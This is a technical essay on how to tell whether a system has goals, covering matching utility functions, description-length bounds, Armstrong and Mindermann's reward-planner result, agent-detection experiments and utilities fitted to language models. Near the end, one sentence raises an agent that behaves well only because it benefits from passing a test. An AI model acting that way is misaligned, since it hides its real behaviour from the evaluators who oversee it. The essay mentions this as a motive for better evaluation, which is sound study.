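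Later papers study other ways of specifying goals. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards with several components can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the pill task, for example, one component could add 1 for each pill and another subtract 1, and we could accept a policy if its totals are at least 1 and at least −1, respectively. Only policies that give exactly one pill meet both thresholds. According to Bowling and colleagues, the extra expressive power always requires violating at least one of their conditions.

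*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with temporal logic, a language for rules such as "never open the valve". Temporal logic can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards can't. Over an endless run, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of opening the valve at each step is certain to break the rule eventually, just as a careless robot is. A Markov reward gives similar scores to policies that are similar enough, so it can't keep a fixed gap between the score of a robot that never opens the valve and the scores of robots with ever smaller chances of opening it at each step.

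*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the conditions themselves. Completeness, for example, requires an agent to compare any two things, such as a walk on the beach with breakfast, or happiness with justice. Some philosophers think such things can be incomparable. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes they can be compared, and the paper recommends considering other ways to describe goals.

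### Goals that depend on the past

Excluding histories also excludes some goals that people rightly care about. Suppose Ana has £20 and promised yesterday to give it to Ben. In a second case, she has £20 but promised nothing. If she keeps the money, she and Ben end up with the same amounts in both cases, but she has broken her word only in the first. A utility function that depends only on who has the money at the end assigns both cases the same utility.

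Adding a written record of the promise to the state, and giving low utility to final states with a record of an unkept promise, doesn't fix this. Ana can avoid the low utility by burning the paper, which is cheaper than paying Ben. A utility function over histories can still give low utility to breaking the promise, even if the paper is burned.

If the state instead includes a permanent log of everything Ana does, burning the paper no longer helps her. But the final state then contains her whole history, so a utility function of the final state alone can depend on whether every entry in the log agrees with an agent function, as the matching utility does.

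## Requiring the utility description to be simpler than the agent

We could let the utility function depend on anything, including the agent's whole history, but require it to be short. "Win at chess" takes three words, while a list of what a chess player would do in every position would be enormously long. The matching utility seems to need the whole list. So perhaps we learn something about an agent from a utility function only when the function is shorter than a direct description of the agent's behaviour.

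Ronny Fernandez defends a version of this requirement in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser. A robot that just twitches does not qualify, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts what it will do. A program that models the whole world and picks the behaviour that best brings about the consequences of twitching would be longer and predict nothing extra.

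Kennaway met a similar idea in another online argument. His opponent wanted to put a simplicity prior on utility functions, which gives shorter ones more probability. He expected matching utilities to then have only a small share of the probability among the functions that fitted a person's behaviour. Kennaway replied that this claim could be true only as a mathematical theorem, and that someone would first have to define a Texas Sharpshooter function mathematically. His opponent thought the claim was an ordinary observation, like knowing that he had hands, because people mostly act for purposes that others can understand. A simple theorem on the question favours Kennaway.

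### Description length

The description length of an object $x$, written $K(x)$ and also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A million zeros have a short description, because one line of code prints them. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record. For a function such as $A$ or $U$, the program takes an input and returns the function's value. $K(x\mid z)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $z$ as an extra input.

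The choice of programming language changes the complexity of $x$ by at most a constant, because we can run a program from one language in another by putting an interpreter in front of it. The constant is the same for every $x$, though it can be very large if one of the languages is strange enough.

$K$ does not depend on running time, so a thousand-bit program that runs for longer than the age of the universe counts as simpler than a two-thousand-bit program that finishes immediately.

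### Why the matching utility is nearly as short as any other

We need a version of the matching utility that singles out $A$, meaning that after every history $A$'s action has a strictly higher expected utility than any other action. The per-step version with halving weights does this in a run of fixed length. Call it $W_A$. A program for $W_A$ can consist of a program for $A$, the horizon $m$, and a few fixed lines that compare the actions and add up the weights. So

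$$K(W_A)\;\le\;K(A)+K(m)+c_1$$

where $c_1$ is the length of the fixed lines.

Now take any other computable utility function $U$ that singles out $A$ under a computable world model $P$. Anyone who has $U$, $P$ and $m$ can recover $A$ by working backwards from the last step, as the walker did with the umbrella. Ties can't stall the calculation, because there aren't any. If the program that does this has length $c_2$, then

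$$K(A)\;\le\;K(U)+K(P)+K(m)+c_2$$

and therefore

$$K(U)\;\ge\;K(A)-K(P)-K(m)-c_2$$

If we supply $P$ and $m$ for free, the two arguments combine into

$$K(W_A\mid P,m)\;\le\;K(U\mid P,m)+c_1+c_2$$

Any function that singles out $A$ is at most $c_1+c_2$ bits shorter than the matching utility function, and this constant is the same for a thermostat and a chess champion.

This is possible for chess because the library is not the shortest description of a perfect player. A short program can play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move, with ties broken alphabetically. The matching utility rewards each move that the search would choose, so its description needs only the rules, the goal and the search. That description is a little longer than "win at chess" but far shorter than the library.

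The theorem doesn't quite refute Kennaway's opponent. A simplicity prior usually gives a function of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so if the constant were 100 bits, some other function could still be $2^{100}$ times as probable as the matching one. But that advantage couldn't grow with the agent's complexity, and its size would depend partly on the programming language.

Another commenter argued that a prior favouring simple goals and beliefs makes very different predictions from a prior favouring simple policies. But with plain $K$ and a fixed horizon, the two priors give each behaviour the same probability up to a fixed factor, because any goal and world model that together single out a behaviour can be turned into a program for it, and any program for a behaviour can be turned into a matching utility function. The commenter may still be right about people, who have limited time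 to think.

### Complexity hidden in beliefs or ties

The world model can make a utility function look much simpler than the behaviour. A taxi driver's goal might be to reach each destination quickly, which is easy to write down, but his turns depend on thousands of streets. This describes him well, but the goal is short because we put most of the detail, including the street map, into his world model $P$.

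The same move produces a new trivial construction, in which any agent $A$ has the goal of avoiding disaster and believes that disaster follows any action $A$ wouldn't take. The goal is then short for every agent, and the world model contains all of $A$. To exclude this construction, we have to count the complexity of the goal and the world model together, and by the second inequality above, $K(U)+K(P)$ is at least $K(A)-K(m)-c_2$.

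A utility function can also be simple because it leaves many behaviours tied for optimal. The constant utility function is extremely short, and every agent maximises it. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, by a forum author writing as Plinthist, deals with this by penalising a utility function for the extra bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that are optimal under it. In the two-step example, if the 32 agent functions are equally likely, the constant function needs $\log_2 32 = 5$ extra bits. The original matching utility leaves four optimal functions and needs 2 extra bits, and the version with halving weights needs none.

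Plinthist then defines an agent's "telos" as the length of its behaviour's description, plus the constant length added by converting a behaviour into a matching utility, minus the length of the best utility description, including the charge. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because the goal of giving the right answer is as complicated to describe as the calculator's behaviour. A paperclip maximiser is supposed to have an enormous amount, because it responds to obstacles in complicated ways, while its goal has a very short description.

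But complicated responses needn't have a long description. If the machine plans perfectly with a short, computable world model, a short program can generate all its responses from the goal, so its telos is at most a constant. Plinthist's definition avoids this bound only because it evaluates actions with Solomonoff's uncomputable prior, the mixture of all computable environments that AIXI uses.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

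So far the agent has always maximised expected utility correctly. People often don't, so anyone who wants to infer their goals from their behaviour also has to work out how they make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that simplicity helps even less with this problem.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may have calculated that she holds the better cards, and want his money. Or she may have judged from his confidence that he holds the better cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but either could explain her call. We might be able to tell from her program which one she has, if we knew what its variables stood for.

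Their model represents a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't recover the reward from it, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. Three splits are especially uninformative:

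| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other |

The greedy planner's reward is a matching utility that depends on the current state. The planner doesn't need a world model because it looks only one step ahead.

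These degenerate pairs are close to the simplest available. Any pair that fits produces the policy when we apply the planner to the reward, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. We can build each degenerate pair from the policy in a few simple operations, so all three are at most a constant longer than the shortest pair that fits. This assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those operations are short, because we could design a language in which the symbol 0 stood for the correct pair and every other pair was extremely long.

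If a planner and a reward fit someone's behaviour, so do the negated reward and a planner that negates its input first, and the two descriptions have almost the same length. For example, a woman who wants to be healthy and mostly looks after herself can also be described as wanting to be ill and mostly failing to act on it.

A machine that optimised the wrong reward could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy such a machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the reward the best policy would have earned.

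They also argue, without a proof, that the split most people would consider sensible is well above the minimum length, because it has to contain a lot of information about human biases. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to capture such details and also classify them as mistakes. People also disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The paper concludes that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply.

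One critic replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion most people don't draw. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that split has degenerate versions too. We could leave the initial conditions empty and make it a law that everything happens exactly as it did. The critic also pointed out that a sensible split could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The degenerate splits, which have to contain the behaviour, would then be slightly longer.

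Armstrong answered that the sensible split yields both the policy and a detailed account of the person's biases, while a degenerate split yields only the policy. The sensible split must therefore be longer, he argued, unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the policy. The critic thought this assumed what it was meant to prove, because if the sensible split is the shortest program for the policy, the account of the biases adds no length.

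The critic is right that this part of the argument is open, and the paper labels it a conjecture. The reversed signs are a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Suppose the sensible pair is the simplest and its negation takes ten more bits to describe. A simplicity prior would then favour the sensible pair by about a thousand to one. But description lengths can differ by more than ten bits between reasonable languages, so another language might favour the negation just as strongly.

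Someone else in the discussion suggested using more evidence, such as people's remarks that they would be exercising if they were more rational. Armstrong replied that remarks are also behaviour, and that we need assumptions about honesty and self-knowledge before we can infer from them what the speaker wants.

### Counting computing time

The theorem about $K$ depends on a search that may take longer than the universe will last. If we require a program to produce each action within a reasonable time, it may no longer be possible to recover $A$ from a short goal, in which case the inequality fails.

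A neural network might play Go by choosing each move in a single pass, without searching. If it has ten million weights of 16 bits each, listing them takes 160 million bits. Describing the goal of winning at Go takes perhaps a few thousand bits, and checking who won a finished game is quick. If no much smaller program can play the same moves in the same time, a matching utility that we can evaluate quickly will also need about 160 million bits. The goal is now far shorter than the matching utility, which is what the original proposal was meant to ensure.

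How much this helps depends on how the measure counts running time. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$. If a search spends one step on each, and we add the number of steps to the length of the program, the total is enormous. A measure that goes back to Leonid Levin adds only the logarithm of the number of steps, about 572 bits here. By that measure a perfect player still has a short description, and the matching utility is again almost as short as the goal.

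A real network also makes mistakes, so the goal of winning isn't enough to determine its moves. A complete description would have to list the positions where it plays a worse move.

Penalising running time doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann add the running time, or its logarithm, to the combined length of the planner and the reward. The planner that ignores its reward takes hardly any longer than the policy, so its total stays close to the minimum. Without access to the reward's source code, the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every possible action to see which one earns the reward. If it can read the code, it can recognise a matching reward, run the policy once and return the answer.

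The Go network is consistent with this, even though "win at Go" is a much shorter description than the weights. A planner that turns "win at Go" into this network's moves, in the same fraction of a second, must contain about as much information as the network does, so we save nothing once we count the planner. The goal is a short description only for someone who already has a good planner, such as a strong human player who can ask herself what she would do in that position.

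Fernandez distinguishes descriptions that are shorter from descriptions that save the observer time. For example, we could work out a chess program's next move by going through its source code on paper, but it is usually better to ask how we would try to win. On this reading, whether a system is goal-directed depends partly on the observer. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by thinking of them as wanting things, which is no reason to think laptops are dangerous.

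### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation of the probability that a system is an agent, judged from its behaviour alone. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. They define a device by a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the history so far, and an agent by a goal, from which they work out its actions by planning.

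Nobody knows in advance which device or which goal is the right one, so they average over all the candidates. Let $d$ range over devices and $u$ over goals, with weights $w_d$ and $w_u$ that each add up to 1, and let $\pi_u$ be a policy that pursues $u$. The two mixtures give a sequence of actions the probabilities

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

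If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. The device mixture learns from repetition. If the triangle makes the same move the first five times it is in a certain situation, the mixture gives those five moves a probability of 1/56, compared with 1/1,024 for random guessing.

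The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. They choose a best action most of the time but make mistakes at an unknown rate, and the calculation averages over all rates from 0 to 1. If only one action is best for a given goal at each of $T$ steps and the triangle always takes it, the probability of its actions given that goal is $1/(T+1)$. The probability under the agent mixture therefore falls only slowly as the triangle continues to play well.

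Each result is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. Lower is better, and a difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
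| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, slightly |

The odds are about 900 to 1 that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon is an agent, and almost 300 million to 1 that the circling triangle is a device. The triangle that takes a slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. Orseau and colleagues had to let agents occasionally change goals in order to classify the triangle that switched balloons as an agent. Without goal changes, the agent description scored 92.14, which was worse than the device description's score.

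The random walk has a 92% probability of being a device, but this means little because blind guessing would take $100\ln 4 \approx 138.6$ nats, fewer than either description.

The result for circling depends heavily on the short list of goals. If we add a fifth goal that rewards each step of the circle and give all five equal weight, the agent description takes about $\ln 5+\ln 26\approx 4.9$ nats, and the circling triangle is classified as an agent. It would be classified as a device again only if the prior gave the circling goal a weight of less than about one in 2.5 million. The experiment didn't include matching utilities, so it didn't test whether a simplicity prior can handle them.

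Orseau and colleagues do discuss larger sets of goals. If the devices include every computable rule, weighted by simplicity, they include an interpreter that can run any agent by doing its planning. Describing an agent as a device is then longer than describing it as an agent by at most the length of that interpreter, so the evidence that something is an agent can never exceed a fixed amount, which is another form of the bound on $K$.

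They suggest using a speed prior for the devices, which also penalises slow programs, but warn that this can overcorrect. The calculation penalises devices for their computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. As one possible correction, they double the penalty on goals, so that a goal of length $\ell$ has weight $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. A matching utility is then penalised by about twice as many bits as the program it contains, so the device description is preferred unless that program is very slow. The doubling is a rough fix, though, because the factor of two doesn't follow from the theory.

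### Weighing a goal against how hard it is to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that charges for complexity and also asks how good the agent's performance is. Let $C$ be a cost equal to a weighted sum of a program's length, the logarithm of the time it takes and the amount of memory it uses. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a world model $P$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

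$$C(\pi')\;\ge\;C(U)+D(P)+g$$

Here $D(P)$ measures how far the world model departs from a standard simplicity prior, which prevents the description from encoding the agent's behaviour in its beliefs. An agent scores highly if its goal and beliefs are simple to describe but no simple agent could pursue the goal as well.

Suppose the goal of winning at Go, including the beliefs, takes 10,000 units to describe, and every program that plays as well as our network is at least 100 million units long. Then $g$ is almost 100 million. If we use the matching utility instead, the goal takes about as long to describe as the network, and the network maximises it perfectly, so $g$ is about zero. A commenter objected that wrapping a policy in a matching utility adds almost nothing to its length. Kosoy answered that this is why the construction fails her test, which requires the goal to be much simpler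 than the policy.

Kosoy at first thought the measure had to count computing time, because a short search program can pursue any short goal. She later noticed that plain description length also works if the standard prior is Solomonoff's, because no program can then carry out the search exactly. In that version, a perfectly goal-directed policy can't be computable.

She also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a well-defined goal, in the sense that if two goals both give it a high score, pursuing one achieves the other nearly as well. This would have partly answered Armstrong and Mindermann. She later said that her formal version was probably false, though another might work.

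A related formula of hers asks how likely a randomly chosen policy would be to do at least as well as the agent. If that probability is $q$, a utility function scores

$$-\log_2 q - K(U)$$

The scores depend heavily on how the random policies are chosen. Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions with two options each, and its program is 10,000 bits long. A sensible goal of 200 bits, which a random policy would achieve as well as the agent does with probability $2^{-1000}$, scores $1{,}000 - 200 = 800$. If the random policies choose each action by tossing a coin, only one sequence in $2^{50{,}000}$ matches the agent, so a utility that rewards matching the agent's actions scores about $50{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 40{,}000$ and beats the sensible goal. One commenter worried about this case, in which the formula would imply that a person's goal is to act like an exact copy of their own brain.

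Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior solves the problem. The agent's own policy then has a probability of roughly $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the matching utility scores about zero however long the run is. But the prior also gives some weight to a program that searches for the best way to achieve $U$. With a computable world model, this program has a length of about $K(U)+K(P)+K(m)$, so no goal can score much more than $K(P)+K(m)$. The prior must also penalise slow programs if a high score is to be possible with a simple world model and a short horizon.

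Other proposals measure complexity and performance separately. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* lists a goal's description length alongside a measure of how widely the policy achieves the goal across environments. Complexity then serves mainly to compare goals that do about equally well on the other measures, and to judge which is more likely to emerge from training.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a chosen utility function or class of utility functions. In their example, a mouse goes left or right, depending on where the cheese is. They suppose its utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, work out how a mouse with that goal should behave, and measure how well this predicts what the mouse does. A matching utility isn't among the candidates, because it depends on the mouse's movements and not just on the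 cheese.

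## Requiring predictions about new situations

So far we have judged utility functions by how well they fit known behaviour. We could also require a function to predict what the agent does in a situation where nobody has observed it before. We would have to choose the function before seeing the behaviour and not change it afterwards, because some function will always fit behaviour we have already seen.

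The idea is older than Dewey's draft. In *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility maximizer*, taw (2009) argued that evolution and markets produce agents that act as if they were maximising their own success. A commenter asked whether any possible behaviour would fit some function. Another replied that it would, and that we should therefore specify the function beforehand, or at least have criteria for whether a function is worth matching.

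The essay also gives an example of a function that fails in a new situation. Evolution favoured people who had many children, but people with birth control and plentiful resources are very bad at maximising their number of offspring. A function that fits our ancestors' behaviour can therefore wrongly predict ours.

### A blocked path

Suppose an agent starts in a maze where one corridor leads four squares east to a goal. Another corridor reaches the same goal by going two squares south, four east and two north. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is. We watch it walk east to the goal and stay there. Then we put it back at the start and block the short corridor with a barrier it can see.

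Before blocking the corridor, we guessed that the agent's utility is the number of steps it spends at the goal in a twelve-step run. The short route scores 9, because the agent arrives on the fourth step. With the barrier in place, the southern route scores 5 and staying at the start scores 0. The function therefore predicts all eight moves of the detour. Guessing each move at random would get all eight right about once in 390,000 attempts.

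| Utility function | What we need to know to write it down | Prediction when the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps at the goal | Where the goal is | Takes the southern corridor |
| 1 for repeating the recorded history | One walk | None, because every action is worth 0 |
| 1 for repeating the recorded moves, whatever the agent observes | One walk | Pushes east against the barrier |
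| 1 for matching the full agent function $A$ | What the agent does in every situation, including this one | Whatever $A$ does |

As in the two-step example, the recorded history fails because the agent has now observed something that the history doesn't contain. The matching utility for $A$ is right only because somebody has already worked out what $A$ does at the barrier.

The location function could have been wrong, because an agent that follows the instruction "go east four times" takes the same first walk but later walks into the barrier.

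The prediction also assumes that the agent has noticed the barrier and knows about the southern corridor. If the agent stayed at the start, we could keep our utility function by supposing that it thought the corridor was a dead end. That might be true, but we would need another test to find out, such as showing the agent the corridor. If we can revise the beliefs we attribute to the agent after every failed prediction, we can keep any utility function we like.

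One successful prediction is also not enough to identify a single utility function. If there is a lamp at the goal, the agent may want to be near the lamp rather than at that location. Both utility functions predict the detour, so we would have to move the lamp to tell them apart.

### Dennett's lectern

Daniel Dennett discussed a similar problem in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics, or from what its designers built it to do. We can also take the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to the system and predicting that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

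This seems to work for everything, which is a problem. Dennett imagines that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern stays put, as a rational agent with that belief and desire would.

He answers that the lectern's beliefs and desires give us no new predictions. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its desires to fit. We likewise choose the matching utility to fit an agent function we already know, however complicated that function is. In the maze, by contrast, we worked out the detour from the position of the goal, without knowing beforehand what the agent would do.

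What we "already have" depends on who we are. Someone who can run the agent's program learns nothing new from the location function. But Dennett thought that even a being who could predict everything from physics would miss something real. A physical prediction of how a stockbroker's fingers will move as she orders shares doesn't reveal that many other ways of ordering them would have served her purpose equally well.

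### Would the agent adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn a related idea of Dennett's, that reasons move agents to act, into an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. They criticise Orseau's calculation because it uses only a system's actual behaviour, and so could count the rock as an agent.

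Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle square of three and chooses left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 75% and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

We can now change the ice, the cheese or both.

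| Chance of moving the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should choose right in the first and last cases and left in the other two, provided it knows about the change, for instance from many trials on the new ice.

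Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every utility. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change, so a slow learner might want the cheese and still fail the test.

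If we build the matching utility from the mouse's behaviour in the first case, it gives 1 for choosing right. Changing the ice or the cheese doesn't change that score, so it predicts "right" in all four cases and is wrong in two. If we build it from the rule by which the mouse learns from its trials, it is correct in all four, because we have put all four answers into it.

A stubborn mouse that always chooses the right-hand side also has a matching utility, and maximises it perfectly. Dewey's construction therefore applies to both mice, but the experiment can distinguish them. The exception is a program that actually searches for actions with a high matching score. If it learned that we had changed which actions scored well, it would act differently, and the test would correctly identify the score as its utility.

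The definition excludes some systems that people often call agents. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will behave as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer adapts.

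### Scoring a goal by its predictions

This test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score instead, partly because the algorithm can give different answers for the same situation, depending on which variables the modeller labels as rules of the environment. The score measures how much better than chance we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues $U$ with some degree of competence:

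$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi'(D\mid o_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $D$ ranges over its decisions, $o_D$ is what it observes before each one, and $n_D$ is the number of options. For each expected utility that an agent could achieve, the model policies $\pi'$ include the most random policy that achieves it, so we assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy measures randomness.

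In a simpler version of the mouse example, there is no ice, and the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which are equally likely. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The model policies choose each direction with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the utility of the result and $\beta$ measures competence. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is $\beta=\ln 2$, and the score is

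$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx0.19$$

The highest possible score for a single choice between two options is $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

| Mouse | Utility depends only on getting the cheese | Utility may also depend on the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
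| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as highly as the one that seeks it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. We could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so a utility function that rewards getting cheese doesn't help us predict its movements. But if utility may depend on the action, a utility function that rewards going left predicts them perfectly. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score in this way. The paper therefore warns against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. Its remedy is to leave the actions out of the utility function, but this fails, as before, if the state includes a log of them.

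The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while the wind sometimes blows it an extra square up. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. They first used the actual reward as $U$, then a neural network that assigns a utility to each location and was fitted to the agent's behaviour.

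| Squares in the goal | Score with the actual reward | Score with the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score with the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because a larger goal is easier to reach and so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The fitted score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does. In theory, the best function should score at least as high as the actual reward. The fitted function scores lower in the first row, probably because the fitting method isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

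In another experiment, when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 with the actual reward and 26.1 with the fitted utility. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. So a fitted function can match an agent's record far better than the goal its designers gave it does.

None of these scores measures predictions about new situations, because each is calculated from the same behaviour used to fit the level of competence and sometimes the utility function. In the maze, the agent that wants to reach the goal and the agent that follows the instruction to go east get the same score until someone puts up the barrier. The paper acknowledges that scores can change when conditions do, and suggests that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

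Even many such experiments could miss an agent that behaves well only because it benefits from passing the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes for the agent's beliefs about its environment and its plans for several steps ahead.

### How much depends on the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese looks just like one that is wandering. Failing to reach a goal doesn't show that an agent lacks it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* partly anticipates this point by treating its score as evidence, so a low score needn't mean there is no goal.

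Their question about how precisely to describe a goal is harder. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? We can answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but we can always think of another variation. After any number of experiments, many utility functions will fit all the results but predict different behaviour in situations we haven't tested.

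In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

We can treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of her surroundings. Whether an agent adapts is just as ambiguous. A mouse that goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right changes its behaviour with the circumstances, but it also follows one fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their own test similarly depends on how the situation is modelled. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the test will identify the mouse's position as its utility.

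Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe every system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would have the goal of doing so, and a rock would have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To call such goals meaningless, we need a further principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work.

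Predictions from different frames can both be right, because they are about different systems. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an observer who considers the thermostat alone will predict that it carries on as before, while an observer who includes the designers will predict that they will install a new thermostat.

Abel and colleagues also mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames, which leads back to Dennett. How well a frame predicts still depends on what the observer knows and which situations she tests. But the matching utility does badly by this standard for every observer, because only someone who already knows $A$ can write it down.

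### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models are convenient for testing a utility function because researchers can put thousands of questions to them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models, up to the generation of GPT-4o, pairs of these outcomes and asked which one they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

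They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with an average $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, to allow for inconsistent answers. To predict how a model will choose between $x$ and $y$, they compare the gap between the averages with the spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, a pet parrot has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

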